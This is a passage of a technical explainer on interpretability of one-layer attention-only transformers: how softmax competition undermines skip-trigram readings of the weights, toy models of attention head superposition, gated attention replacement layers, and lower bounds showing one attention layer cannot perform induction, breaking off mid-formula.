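Suppose a source has a QK entry of 4 and an OV entry of 3, and all other tokens have OV entries of 0. Its contribution then varies with the company it keeps:

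| Other tokens in the text | Attention to the source | Added to the logit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens scoring 0 | 96.5% | 2.89 |
| 100 tokens scoring 0 | 35.3% | 1.06 |
| 2 tokens scoring 0 and 1 scoring 7 | 4.7% | 0.14 |

The head multiplies the output's odds by 18 in the first text, by 2.9 in the second and by 1.15 in the third. The OV entry of 3 is therefore the most this source can add to the output's logit. In the third text, a token that adds nothing to any logit nearly eliminates the skip-trigram's effect.

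### A task that skip-trigrams can't solve

In 2023, a critic of the skip-trigram description used this effect to construct a counterexample. The training text consists of four equally common strings: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. The model has to predict the letter after Q.

The rule is an exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two statements is true, here "the first letter is A" and "the second letter is D". No single letter helps predict T, because T follows each of A, B, C and D half the time.

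In a sum of skip-trigrams, the logit of T minus the logit of F has the form

$$d = b + \alpha_{\text{first}} + \beta_{\text{second}},$$

where $b$ is the contribution of Q, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the scores of the two earlier letters. Adding up the differences for two strings at a time gives

$$d_{AC} + d_{BD} = 2b + \alpha_A + \alpha_B + \beta_C + \beta_D = d_{AD} + d_{BC} .$$

To predict all four strings correctly, the left side would have to be positive and the right side negative, which is impossible. A sum of skip-trigrams can get three strings right, but only by being badly wrong about the fourth. The lowest possible loss for such a sum is 0.69, the same as guessing between T and F.

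Two attention heads solve the task. The original example uses scores of 100,000, but 10 is enough. From the position of Q, the heads work as follows:

| Source | Score in head 1 | Head 1 promotes | Score in head 2 | Head 2 promotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −10 | nothing | 10 | nothing |
| B | 10 | nothing | −10 | nothing |
| C | 0 | T | 0 | F |
| D | 0 | F | 0 | T |
| Q | −10 | nothing | −10 | nothing |

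If the text is "ACQ", head 1 puts over 99.9% of its attention on C and promotes T. Head 2 puts nearly all of its attention on A and adds nothing. If the text is "BCQ", head 1 attends to B instead, and head 2 attends to C and promotes F. Head 1 handles the strings that start with A, and head 2 handles those that start with B. With OV entries of 5, the correct letter gets a probability of about 99.3%.

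One head can't do this, whatever its dimension. Its contribution to $d$ is a fraction with a positive denominator, so multiplying $d$ by that denominator preserves its sign and gives a sum with one term per letter. The contradiction above then applies again. A single head can still depart from a sum of skip-trigrams, since competition changes the size of its contributions, but exclusive-or requires at least two heads.

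### Longer patterns

Adding a token to the pattern would solve this task. A skip-quadgram such as "A … C … Q T" has two earlier tokens, so four skip-quadgrams could list the answers. The critic argued that longer patterns don't solve the problem in general, because for any fixed pattern length, a one-layer attention-only transformer with enough heads and a large enough vocabulary can compute something that patterns of that length can't.

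An example with a third letter, E or G, shows why. The answer switches between T and F whenever any one of the three letters changes. Each skip-quadgram depends on only two of the letters. Every combination of two letters occurs once among the four strings that end in T and once among the four that end in F, so the sums cancel as before.

Four heads are enough, one for each combination of the first two letters. In the head for "AC", B and D get an attention score of 10 and promote nothing, A and C get −10, and E and G get 0 and promote the correct answers. If the text starts with anything other than "AC", a mismatched letter receives the attention and the head adds nothing. Each additional letter doubles the number of heads needed, so a model with 12 heads could handle four letters this way but not five.

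Dana, Pydi and Chevaleyre (2024), in *Memorization in Attention-only Transformers*, derive a much larger capacity. They calculate that a one-layer model of width $d$ with $H$ heads of dimension $d_h$ can memorize the next token for $H d_h + d$ texts, regardless of their length. With 12 heads of dimension 64 and a width of 768, that is 1,536 texts. But the formula can't hold for every set of texts, because a single head fails on the four exclusive-or strings no matter how wide it is.

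Dana and colleagues trained models to memorize a next token for each of the 2,500 token pairs from a vocabulary of 50. Accuracy rose linearly with the number of heads, and faster than the formula predicts. But each text had only one token before the current one, so the experiments didn't test how earlier tokens interact.

### Competition in trained models

The weights for the exclusive-or task were chosen by hand, so they don't show whether training would find similar ones. The critic expected the task to be easy to learn. Two studies of small trained models provide relevant evidence.

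*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* uses sequences of three names, such as "John Mary Mary", after which the model must predict the name that occurs only once. With six names, there are 60 sequences. A model with one head gave each of the two names a probability of about 50%, while a model with two heads was always right. The first head promotes both names. The second mainly promotes the correct name and suppresses the other, so the heads' contributions to the wrong name roughly cancel.

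The study compares its argument to AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris's argument that one-layer attention-only transformers can represent more than skip-gram models can. But this task is weaker evidence than exclusive-or, because a simple sum can solve it if a skip-trigram's score can depend on position. The sum adds 1 to a name's logit for appearing in the first two places and subtracts 1 for appearing in the third. For "John Mary Mary", this gives John 1 and Mary 0.

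Competition still helps explain the second head. On average, it attends to the third name and to whichever of the first two names differs from it. In a one-layer model, each key depends only on its own token and position, so the third name can't affect the ratio of attention between the first two, only how much attention is left for them. Suppose John has nine times Mary's weight before normalization, at every position. When Mary is repeated, John gets 82% of the attention and Mary's first mention gets 9%. When John is repeated, Mary gets 5% and John's first mention gets 47%. Averaged over both cases, the unrepeated name gets 44% and the first mention of the repeated name gets 28%. An average attention pattern can therefore make a head appear to identify which name comes next when it has only a fixed preference between names.

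*An OV Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* describes a model that relies on such preferences. It has one layer and two heads, and each text contains two signal numbers from 1 to 4. Every unordered pair of signals has its own correct next token. After training, the model solved the task perfectly, usually with the two heads ranking the signals in opposite orders:

- Head 0 attends to 2 if it is present, otherwise to 3, then 4, then 1.
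- Head 1 attends to 1 if it is present, otherwise to 4, then 3, then 2.

Suppose the signals are 3 and 4. Head 0 attends to 3, which it does only when there is no 2, so it promotes the answers for the pairs (3, 1), (3, 3) and (3, 4). Head 1 attends to 4, which it does only when there is no 1, so it promotes the answers for (4, 2), (4, 3) and (4, 4). The answer for 3 and 4 is the only one that both heads promote. Each head thus uses the absence of a token it doesn't attend to.

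An ordinary sum of skip-trigrams could also have solved this task, with each signal adding 3 to the score for its own double and 2 to the score for every other pair that contains it. The trained model used competition even though the task didn't require it, which suggests that the effect isn't confined to specially designed puzzles. But both studies used tiny vocabularies and artificial rules, so they can't show how much competition matters in language.

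### Competing skip-trigrams

Elhage and colleagues had noted in a footnote that the attention pattern technically depends on every possible source token up to the destination, because the softmax normalizes all the scores together. They didn't explore the consequences, and their main text describes one-layer models as an ensemble of bigram and skip-trigram models whose tables one can read directly from the weights. The critic, and at least some other readers, took this as a claim that a one-layer model is mathematically equivalent to such an ensemble.

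One of the framework's co-authors replied that the example was clarifying. They had known that skip-trigrams compete for attention, but hadn't realized this could produce such behaviour. They didn't think this made skip-trigrams the wrong units. A skip-trigram names a pair of entries in the QK and OV matrices, and the QK entry measures how strongly the head tends to apply it. The phrase "independent skip-trigram models" meant that the heads were independent of one another, not the skip-trigrams within each head.

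The co-author compared this to proteins, which bind to one another with different strengths. A protein with a high affinity can block one with a lower affinity. A table of affinities is still correct, but predicting what will bind also requires knowing which proteins are present.

This reply is right about the mathematics. In the exclusive-or model, the tables contain everything needed to predict the output, provided that the reader applies the softmax to the whole text. But accepting the reply means accepting the critic's central point. Treating "C … Q T" as a contribution that adds to the others gives the wrong answer whenever the first letter is B, so a list of separate skip-trigrams doesn't completely specify the model.

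### Distance, repetition and context

Another co-author thought that one-layer models clearly do more than apply skip-trigrams, and suggested several other things they probably do. These are conjectures, but most follow from how attention is computed.

A head can make a skip-trigram weaken with distance. "Keep … in mind" is a phrase only if the words are close together, so the score for "keep" should fall with distance. When no phrase matches, the head's attention must go elsewhere. It can go to the first token of the text if that token has a fairly high score and attending to it promotes nothing. Suppose the first token scores 4, and "keep" scores 8 minus 0.1 for each token of distance. Ignoring the other tokens, "keep" gets 95% of the attention from 10 tokens away and 12% from 60 tokens away.

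The first token's score also determines how a head responds to repeated tokens. If the first token scores 0 and a source token scores 10, one copy of the source takes more than 99.99% of the attention, so further copies make almost no difference. If the first token scores 5 and the source scores 0, one copy gets 0.67% of the attention, two get 1.33% and ten get 6.3%, so attention to the source grows almost in proportion to the number of copies. Heads in GPT-2 also have rules that involve counts or absences.

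The skip-trigram description works best in the second case. When most of the attention is on the first token, the softmax denominator hardly changes, so each source contributes nearly the same amount in every text. But such a head has much effect only if its OV entries are large enough to make up for the small attention weights on the other tokens.

Heads might also detect the kind of text being processed. Words like "return" and "yield" are much more common in Python code than elsewhere. A head could attend to them from any destination and promote tokens common in code. Enough attention to these words could saturate the head, making it respond more to the type of text than to the exact number of keywords. Finally, a head that always attends to the previous token can ignore the current one almost entirely. This would help after "'t", where the previous token distinguishes "can't" from "don't".

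### How well the description fits language models

The counterexample proves that skip-trigrams can't describe every one-layer model, but they could still be a good approximation to models trained on ordinary text. Participants in REMIX, a month-long interpretability programme that Redwood Research first ran in the winter of 2022–23, looked into this. The critic reported their informal finding that a model was "somewhat but not excellently described" by bigrams and skip-trigrams, but gave no numbers.

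That verdict is too vague to resolve much. A useful test would compare a trained model with the best possible sum of bigrams and skip-trigrams on the same text and report the difference in loss. A small difference would mean that competition rarely matters for prediction, even if it is easy to find in the weights. The critic also said there was no persuasive evidence on whether the approximation helps interpretability in practice.

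### Can weights be understood without the data?

The deeper disagreement is about what it means to understand a weight. Elhage and colleagues wrote that multiplying out the matrices had made every parameter "contextualized and understandable". For the critic, that would require being able to see a parameter's role without looking at the other parameters or the data. The exclusive-or heads don't meet this standard. B's score of 10 makes sense only because C and D score 0, and it matters only because B occurs in the same texts as C and D.

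The critic's example from language is a head that attends to nouns in news articles and promotes related nouns. Some of the same words appear in Python files, where the associations don't apply. The head could turn off there by attending strongly to Python keywords and adding nothing. A search for the largest OV entries would find the noun associations but not the condition under which they operate, because the keywords' columns are zero.

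The first co-author agreed that data is useful, just as watching a program run helps with reverse-engineering it. But they wanted to know whether models will be safe on inputs unlike those in training, and an explanation based on one kind of text may fail on another. In an early, casual investigation, they had looked at a language model only on arithmetic problems and found components that seemed to have clear roles. On the full training distribution, these components were often mainly doing something else.

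In the protein analogy, one can record all the affinities or only which proteins block which in practice. The second record is shorter and easier to use, but it doesn't help predict how a new protein will behave. Similarly, saying that the exclusive-or model "computes an exclusive-or" summarizes its behaviour on the four training strings, but doesn't predict what it will do on "ABCQ". The tables allow a prediction because they show that B absorbs head 1's attention, A absorbs head 2's, and neither promotes anything.

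Later work at Anthropic shows how much the data matters for deciding which weights to read. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* expands a one-layer transformer with an MLP into direct connections between tokens, positions, MLP features and outputs, which turns 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million weights. The largest direct-path weight from the token "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Helpful and harmful weights occur at every size, so a list of the largest weights can mix real patterns with noise.

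The researchers then measured how much each weight changed the model's predictions, averaged over about 537 million tokens of training text. On this measure, the weight from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the top weights from "IN", and the top-ranked tokens were now plausible continuations in capital letters. Removing the least effective 70% of all weights raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.1. These results cover the whole model, so they don't isolate competition for attention, but they support the critic's view that the weights alone aren't enough to determine which entries matter in practice.

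Olah and colleagues suggest that interference weights may be the main obstacle to analysing a model as a whole, independently of particular texts. They compare four low-compute methods for finding real weights. One ranks weights by size without using data, and the other three use how often a weight has an effect or how large its effects are on average. Olah and colleagues think alignment research can probably ignore interference weights, but say this claim needs serious scrutiny.

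The co-author's concern about unfamiliar inputs also applies here. A filter based on training text discards the "utions" weight because it does nothing useful on that text, but the weight remains in the model and can act on text that training didn't cover. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that such weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail.

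## How heads separate phrases that the tables confuse

Competition for attention makes the tables harder to read, but it also gives a head a way to avoid skip-trigram bugs. "Keep … in" should lead to "mind" and "keep … at" to "bay", but the OV column for "keep" promotes both "mind" and "bay" in either case. A model can avoid this error by devoting more heads to it, or by using the attention that "keep" takes away from other tokens.

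### One head per destination

The simple solution is to use a separate head for each destination token. One head attends to "keep" only from "in" and promotes "mind", and another attends to "keep" only from "at" and promotes "bay". When the text contains no "keep", both heads attend to a token that adds nothing to the output, such as the first token of the text.

Sources can share these heads because each source has its own OV column. The head for "keep … in mind" could also handle "arrive … at noon". The model therefore needs as many heads as the largest number of conflicting destinations for any one source. "Keep" needs two heads here.

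A model with 12 heads can't go far beyond that. Sharing also complicates the QK matrices, since a head would have to attend to "keep" from "in" but not "at", and to "arrive" from "at" but not "in". Thousands of such arbitrary choices are hard to fit into a rank-64 table.

### Releasing a suppressed word

A single head can separate the two phrases if the direct path helps. The earlier argument against this counted only what "keep" adds to the logits. It left out what the head stops adding when "keep" draws attention away from another token.

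Suppose a head normally rests on the current token $d$. When a source $s$ appears, the head gives it a share $a$ of its attention and leaves $1-a$ on $d$. It then adds the following to the logit of an output $c$:

$$a\,\text{OV}(s,c) + (1-a)\,\text{OV}(d,c) = \text{OV}(d,c) + a\,\big[\text{OV}(s,c) - \text{OV}(d,c)\big].$$

The first term on the right is present with or without the source. It depends only on the destination and output tokens, so the direct path can cancel it. The second term is the change that the source causes, and it also depends on both of those tokens. The factored form behind skip-trigram bugs had no such term.

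To use this, the head can suppress "mind" at "in" and "bay" at "at". Let both of these OV entries be −5 and all others 0, and let the direct path add 5 to each of the two words to make up for it. Without "keep", the predictions are the ordinary bigram ones. With the same attention weights as in the earlier example, "keep" makes these changes:

| Current token | Attention to "keep" | Change to "mind" | Change to "bay" |
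|---|---|---|---|
| in | 0.8 | 0.8 × (0 + 5) = 4 | 0 |
| at | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 × (0 + 5) = 2 |

The two correct phrases get the same boost as before, and the two bugs disappear. The head does this by no longer suppressing a word.

Anyone who looked for these phrases in the tables would probably miss them. The OV column for "keep" contains only zeros, so listing its top outputs finds nothing. The phrases depend on negative entries in the columns for "in" and "at", which seem only to make common bigrams less likely.

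### Where the bug returns

"Keep" raises the logit of "mind" only by drawing attention away from "in", and any other source token can do the same. Suppose the head also attends to "arrive", for phrases such as "arrive … in time" and "arrive … at noon". If the head places 0.8 of its attention at "in" on "arrive", the logit of "mind" again rises by 4, so the head promotes "arrive … in mind" as strongly as "keep … in mind".

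The OV column for "arrive" can suppress "mind" instead. An entry of −5 for "mind" gives a change of 0.8 × (−5 + 5) = 0 after "in". The same entry lowers "mind" by 2 after "at", which matters little because "mind" is already rare there. But every source the head attends to now needs entries for words from other sources' phrases, and a head of dimension 64 can't set all of these independently.

Some combinations are impossible at any dimension. For a given output, the bracket in the formula is a source term minus a destination term. The brackets for "keep … in" and "arrive … at" therefore have the same sum as those for "keep … at" and "arrive … in". If a head attends in all four contexts and promotes a word in the first two, it must also promote that word in at least one of the others. The same cancellation prevents a sum of skip-trigrams from computing an exclusive-or.

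*A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions* (2025) proposes changing the architecture instead. Its "hyper-attention" adds terms that depend on three tokens at once, so a head can treat "keep" and "in" as a combination. This would also cover cases the releasing head can't. The paper attributes the bug to the pairwise form of ordinary attention, but pairwise attention can already separate "in mind" from "at bay" when the head rests on the current token.

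### Anthropic's toy models

The toy models that Anthropic described in May 2023 isolate this conflict because their skip-trigrams are OV-incoherent, meaning that the same source token must produce a different output for each destination token. A later replication used whole numbers as tokens. The next token was 6 once 0 and 1 had both appeared, 7 once 0 and 2 had both appeared, and so on.

Once the skip-trigrams outnumbered the heads in these models, the heads began to overlap. Anthropic interpreted this overlap as attention head superposition. The idea comes from networks that represent more features than they have dimensions. A layer might likewise store more attention patterns than it has heads if only a few patterns are active at a time. Anthropic concluded that studying a head in isolation could be misleading.

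*Gated Attention Blocks*, a project from a 2023 training programme for alignment researchers, illustrates the idea with three skip-trigrams in two heads. In an example with invented numbers, head 1 adds 10 to the logit of 6 and 7 to the logit of 8 when it attends to 0. Head 2 adds 10 to the logit of 7 and 7 to the logit of 8.

| Current token | Heads that attend to 0 | Added to 6 | Added to 7 | Added to 8 |
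|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | head 1 | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| 2 | head 2 | 0 | 10 | 7 |
| 3 | both | 10 | 10 | 14 |

The right answer comes first in every row, with a probability of at least 95% among these three outputs. Neither head ranks 8 first by itself, so the third skip-trigram appears only when the two heads are summed. In principle, every combination of heads can have its own output, which would let 12 heads distinguish 4,095 destinations for one source. But the gaps between the logits shrink as the combinations get larger, so the weights would have to be much bigger.

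### The correction

In May, Anthropic did not yet understand the algorithm that its models had learned. In July 2023, Anthropic explained how a simpler model manages with only two heads. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Head 0 always attends to the current token. It promotes the output that would be right if the source were present, so at 1 it promotes 6 and at 2 it promotes 7.
2. Head 1 attends to the source 0 if the text contains it, and there it adds nothing.
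3. If there is no 0, head 1 attends to the current token and subtracts exactly what head 0 adds.

The two heads cancel, making every next token equally likely, unless there is a 0. In that case, head 1 cancels only a little of head 0's prediction, and most of it remains. For example, if head 0 adds 5 to the correct output and head 1 puts 90% of its attention on the source, head 1 subtracts only 0.5, leaving a boost of 4.5.

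Head 1 is the releasing head from the "keep" example. Head 0 attends only to the current token, so its output is a table of bigrams, which the direct path could supply in a language model. The toy models had trivial embeddings and unembeddings, so their direct path had no bigram table to train. They therefore needed two heads where a model with trained embeddings needs one.

Trained models didn't separate the two roles this neatly. They divided the skip-trigrams between the heads, so each head promoted the outputs of some and cancelled the outputs of others. That explains why every skip-trigram had appeared to be spread over several heads. After finding the algorithm, Anthropic was no longer certain that "attention head superposition" was the best name for it, at least in the strict sense of superposition, where features are directions in activation space.

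These doubts seem justified. The May interpretation counted the skip-trigrams and assumed that each one should have its own head. But the algorithm has only two parts, a prediction and a cancellation, and two heads are enough for both. One critic concluded that a model that spreads a computation over several heads hasn't necessarily run out of room, and may be using an algorithm that nobody has recognized yet.

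### A conflict between sources

Greenspan and Wynroe studied the reverse case in the signal-number model described in the previous section. The destination is always the token 0, and the conflict is between the sources. Each of the ten pairs of signals has its own answer, so what a head should copy from one signal depends on the other. They called this "OV-coherent" superposition, and their evidence was that the two heads had learned opposite rankings.

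The same critic replied that one head could solve the task without any ranking. The head gives half its attention to each signal and uses the simple scores given earlier, 3 for a signal's own double and 2 for each other pair that contains it. With signals 3 and 4, the pair (3, 4) scores 2, the doubles (3, 3) and (4, 4) score 1.5, and the rest score 1 or less. Multiplying every score in the table by 10 gives the right answer a probability of about 98.7%. A head of dimension 4 can represent this table exactly, and the heads in the main experiment had dimension 5.

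The critic also objected to the word "superposition". *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two terms. A neuron or head is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. Superposition is one possible explanation of polysemanticity, in which the network stores more sparse features than it has dimensions by using directions that are nearly at right angles. There are ten answers and only two heads, but a single head has enough dimensions for all ten, so the count alone is no evidence of superposition.

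One of the two authors answered that they had found the one-head solution on paper before training anything. Their better argument for the ranking was that two heads of dimension 1 could still solve the task perfectly, although the simple table doesn't fit into heads that small. When the heads were large enough for the simple solution, training still produced the rankings instead. The author accepted that the project had used "superposition" loosely and was less impressed by it in retrospect, but still expected that heads in large models might divide up important tokens by ranking them in opposite orders.

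The results support a claim about what training produces, though less clearly for the smallest heads. With heads of dimension 1 or 2, some training runs produced a different scheme, in which both heads attended to the same signals to different degrees. Greenspan and Wynroe found this harder to interpret.

### Five features in two heads

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a toy model that fits the strict meaning of superposition better. It has five "true" attentional features, each with its own attention pattern and OV matrix. The patterns are drawn at random for each sample, the OV matrices are random but fixed, and both are mostly zeros. The model must use only two heads to reproduce the sum of the five features' outputs, with negative values set to zero. It learns a mixing matrix that combines the five attention patterns into two, and uses the same matrix to combine the five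 OV matrices.

The mixing matrix gives each feature $k$ two numbers, its weight in each head, which form a vector $m_k$ in the plane. If $A_k$ is the feature's attention pattern and $O_k$ its OV matrix, multiplying out the two heads gives

$$\sum_k \sum_l (m_k \cdot m_l)\; A_k \otimes O_l .$$

The terms with $k = l$ are the features themselves. In the other terms, one feature's information moves along another feature's attention pattern. These unwanted terms vanish only if the vectors are at right angles, and at most two vectors in a plane can be at right angles to each other. For example, if the five vectors were the corners of a regular pentagon at distance 1 from the centre, the unwanted terms would have weights of 0.31 and −0.81.

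When Anthropic plotted the five learned vectors, their arrangement strongly resembled those in earlier toy models of superposition in neurons, where features often formed regular shapes. Signs of superposition tended to disappear when the OV matrices were dense. Sparse matrices make it less likely that an unwanted term affects an output that another feature is using, so overlap does less harm.

This experiment avoids the ambiguity of the skip-trigram models because it specifies the true features in advance. It is also more artificial, because the model is given its attention patterns. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether real queries and keys could produce the mixed patterns. A linear mixture can also contain negative attention weights, which a softmax can't produce.

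Some evidence comes from a model that had to learn its own attention patterns. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) examines second-layer heads that copy using skip-trigrams. The network must distinguish 12,800 classes with only eight heads of dimension 8, but each sequence requires comparing just two of the classes. Superposition should be useful under these conditions. The heads' effects were not simply additive, which suggests that the heads depend on one another, though the study presents this as preliminary evidence.

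### Gated attention blocks

If several heads share a pattern, one can train a replacement in which they don't. *Gated Attention Blocks* tried this on models trained on OV-incoherent skip-trigrams. The largest model had four heads and was trained on five skip-trigrams, from "0 … 1 6" to "0 … 5 10", in texts of 11 tokens.

The project counted a skip-trigram as belonging to one head if the model still ranked the right output first with any or all of the other heads removed. By this test, four of the trained model's skip-trigrams each had their own head, and the fifth, "0 … 4 9", was spread over all four heads.

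The replacement layer has twice as many heads, and each head has a gate for every pair of destination and source. The gate is the product of a number computed from the destination and a number computed from the source, clipped to between 0 and 1. It multiplies the attention weight after the softmax, so a head can output zero without having to attend to a token that has little effect on the output.

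The new layer is trained to reproduce the old layer's outputs, with a penalty when several gates open on the same pair of tokens. The penalty is based on raising each gate to the power 0.6 and adding the results. One fully open gate gives 1, two half-open gates give 1.32, and four quarter-open gates give 1.74, so using a single head for each pair keeps the penalty low. The output weights have a fixed size, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the gates and enlarging the weights to compensate.

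In the eight-head replacement, every skip-trigram belonged to a single head. The method also worked on a model with two heads and three skip-trigrams, a model with three heads and four skip-trigrams, and models with overlapping weights that the researchers had set by hand.

It's unclear how much of this success is due to the gates. Eight heads are enough to give each of five skip-trigrams its own head, and the researchers didn't thoroughly compare the replacement with an ungated layer of the same size or a gated layer without the penalty. They also didn't check closely whether the replacement computes its outputs the way the original does. A layer that imitates the outputs of the two-head algorithm with one head per destination would pass their test but hide the cancellation that the original model uses.

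The method also has narrower limits. The researchers knew the skip-trigrams in advance, but nobody knows them for a language model. Their models had no position information or layer normalization. The penalty compares heads that attend to the same source, so it may not separate heads that attend to different sources, as in the signal-number task. It also can't separate heads in different layers.

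One reader pointed out a further gap. Suppose a source token holds more information than one head can carry, so each of three tasks needs two heads. Three heads could share the work, with heads 1 and 2 handling the first task, 2 and 3 the second, and 3 and 1 the third. Six heads could instead work in separate pairs, one pair per task. Both arrangements open two gates per task and incur the same penalty, so the penalty does not steer training toward the one that is easier to understand.

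Later projects applied wide replacement layers to language models. Jermyn and colleagues trained one with a penalty that favours splitting independent skip-trigrams into separate, very simple heads. They found heads for specific skip-trigrams, but the results were always somewhat messy, which they suspected was due to their training setup. He, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced attention layers with thousands of heads that each write in a single direction and are rarely active. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* drops the requirement that a pattern belong to one head, and the components it finds in attention layers typically span several.

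## What one attention layer cannot compute

A copying head can promote a name that appeared earlier in the text, but it can't look up which word came after that name. This lookup is the induction task. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) defines it for every position in a text. The model must find the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token and output the token right after it, or output a special symbol for "none" if the current token hasn't appeared before. After "A B C D A", for example, the right output is B.

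### Reordering the text

Suppose that a one-layer model has no information about positions. At the last token, each head computes a weighted average over the tokens so far. The weight and the value of each token depend only on that token and the last one, so the order of the earlier tokens does not affect the head's output.

The texts "A B C D A" and "A D C B A" contain the same tokens and end in the same one. Every head therefore produces the same output for both, and so does the model. But the correct next token is B for the first text and D for the second. If the two texts are equally common, the best the model can do is give B and D half the probability each, for a loss of 0.69 nats.

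This limit holds for any number of heads, vector width or numerical precision. Adding an MLP after the attention layer doesn't help either, because the MLP receives the same input for both texts. A second attention layer does help, because it can use a difference between the vectors the first layer produces. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so after the first layer, the vector at the second position contains information from "A B" in one text and from "A D" in the other.

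### What positions change

Real models have information about positions, and the argument above then fails. A head that always attends to the second position predicts B in the first text and D in the second. But this rule only works if the earlier A comes first. Two more texts show the difficulty:

| Text | Position of the earlier A | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| A B C D A | 1 | B |
| A D C B A | 1 | D |
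| C B A D A | 3 | D |
| C D A B A | 3 | B |

This is another form of the exclusive-or task from the discussion of skip-trigrams. Moving the A changes the answer, and so does swapping B and D. The first and last texts together have the same tokens in the same positions as the middle two. A sum of skip-trigrams therefore can't get all four right, even if each score depends on position. By the same reasoning as before, a single head in an attention-only model can't either, whatever its dimension.

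Several heads can. Suppose every text begins with a start token that adds nothing when a head attends to it. For each earlier position $j$, the model uses two heads, which work as follows at the last token:

- If the token at $j-1$ differs from the current token, both heads attend to it. One raises its logit and the other lowers it by the same amount, so they cancel.
- If the token at $j-1$ matches the current token, the first head attends to position $j$ and raises the logit of the token there. The second head attends to the start token and adds nothing.

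Suitable scores are easy to find. Both heads give position $j-1$ a score of 60. The first gives position $j$ a score of 50, and the second gives 50 to the start token. All other positions score 0, and any token that matches the current one loses 20. (If the tokens at $j-1$ and $j$ both match, the first head stays at $j-1$, but the two tokens are the same.)

Each pair of heads promotes the token at $j$ only if the current token came just before it. If the current token has occurred several times, larger OV entries for later positions give the most recent occurrence the most weight. This takes about two heads per token of text, or roughly 4,100 heads for the full context of Elhage and colleagues' models. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) points out that a model with an MLP after the attention layer can instead gather the whole text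 into one vector and use the MLP to compute the rest, provided its vectors are as long as the text.

If a model has positional information, one attention layer can perform induction if it is large enough. Showing that a small layer can't requires a proof that covers every possible choice of weights.

### The bound on size

Sanford and colleagues prove the following. If a one-layer transformer with $h$ heads, embedding dimension $m$ and $p$ bits of precision solves the induction task for texts of length $n$ over a vocabulary of three symbols, then

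$$hmp = \Omega(n).$$

The symbol $\Omega(n)$ means "at least some fixed multiple of $n$". A precision of $p$ bits means that rounding the model's intermediate results to $p$ bits doesn't change its outputs.

The theorem covers many more models than the attention-only transformer. Queries, keys and values can be any functions of a token and its position, not just matrix products. After the attention layer, the model can apply any function to the vector at each position. The bound holds even with an MLP of unlimited size, because the heads can bring only a limited amount of information to the last position.

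The proof uses a game called INDEX. Alice has a string of $k$ bits, $f_1, \dots, f_k$, and Bob has a number $i^*$ between 1 and $k$. Alice sends Bob one message, and he must then name the bit $f_{i^*}$. She doesn't know his number, so her message must be at least $k$ bits long. If it were shorter, two different strings would produce the same message, and Bob would give the wrong answer for one of them when $i^*$ is a position where they differ.

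Sanford and colleagues show that a one-layer transformer that performs induction would let Alice send a message whose length depends on the size of the model:

1. Alice and Bob write a text together, using the symbols 0, 1 and "?". Alice's bits fill every second position. Bob puts a "?" just before bit number $i^*$ and a 0 before each of the others. The text ends with another "?". If Alice has 101 and Bob has the number 2, the text is "0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?".
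2. The induction task at the last "?" is to find the earlier "?" and output the token after it, which is the bit Bob needs.
3. Because of the softmax, each head's output there is a fraction whose numerator and denominator are both sums over the tokens. Each sum splits into a part from Alice's tokens and a part from Bob's.
4. Alice knows that the last token is "?", so she can compute her part without Bob. For each head, she sends the weighted average of her values, which is $m$ numbers, and the logarithm of her part of the denominator. Rounding each number to a few times $p$ bits is accurate enough.
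5. Bob adds his own part, works out the output of every head, and runs the rest of the model himself. This gives him $f_{i^*}$.

Alice's message has at most $Chmp$ bits, for some constant $C$. Since she needs at least $k$ bits and the text has $n = 2k+1$ tokens,

$$hmp \ge \frac{n-1}{2C}.$$

*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) applies the same game to another lookup, in which the model reads a list of a graph's edges and must find the only edge that leaves a given point. The size of a one-layer model that can do this must grow at least in proportion to the number of edges.

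### What a second layer adds

A two-layer transformer can solve the induction task with one head in each layer, constant width and precision proportional to $\log n$, provided the vocabulary has at most $n$ tokens. If the text grows from a thousand tokens to a million, the product $hmp$ for this model roughly doubles, while the lower bound on $hmp$ for one layer becomes a thousand times larger.

One layer lacks a way to tell which token came before a given position. To find B in "A B C D A", the last A has to recognize B as the token that followed the earlier A, but B's key depends only on B and its position. The earlier A is easy to find, but its value contains nothing about B. In a two-layer model, the first layer copies each token's predecessor into the vector at its position. Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *The Transformer Cookbook*, illustrate this with the text "A C A B D A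 C D C A":

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | C | A | B | D | A | C | D | C | A |
| Predecessor, from layer 1 | – | A | C | A | B | D | A | C | D | C |

The second-layer head computes its query from the current token, its keys from each position's preceding token, and its values from the token at each position. At position 10, the query "A" matches positions 2, 4 and 7. A small bias towards later positions sends nearly all the attention to position 7, so the head promotes C.

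With two layers, a single message is no longer enough in the communication game, because the first layer mixes the two players' tokens. The vector at each of Alice's positions now contains Bob's token from the position before it, so she can't compute the second layer's keys without first hearing from Bob.

Further layers allow chains of lookups. Sanford and colleagues give the example "b a e b c a b e b d e a". Induction at the last "a" finds the previous "a" and returns the "b" after it. Repeating the step from that "b" finds the previous "b" and returns the "c" after it. They show that $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers are enough for $k$ such steps, so two layers are enough for ordinary induction and six for 16 steps.

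### Composition and brackets

Looking up one fact and then using the result to look up another is called function composition. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, use the example of a prompt that lists the mother of each person and the profession of each mother, then asks for the profession of John's mother. Let each function have $n$ possible inputs and outputs, and let the layer have $H$ heads that each output $d$ numbers with $p$ bits of precision. If

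$$H(d+1)p < n \log_2 n,$$

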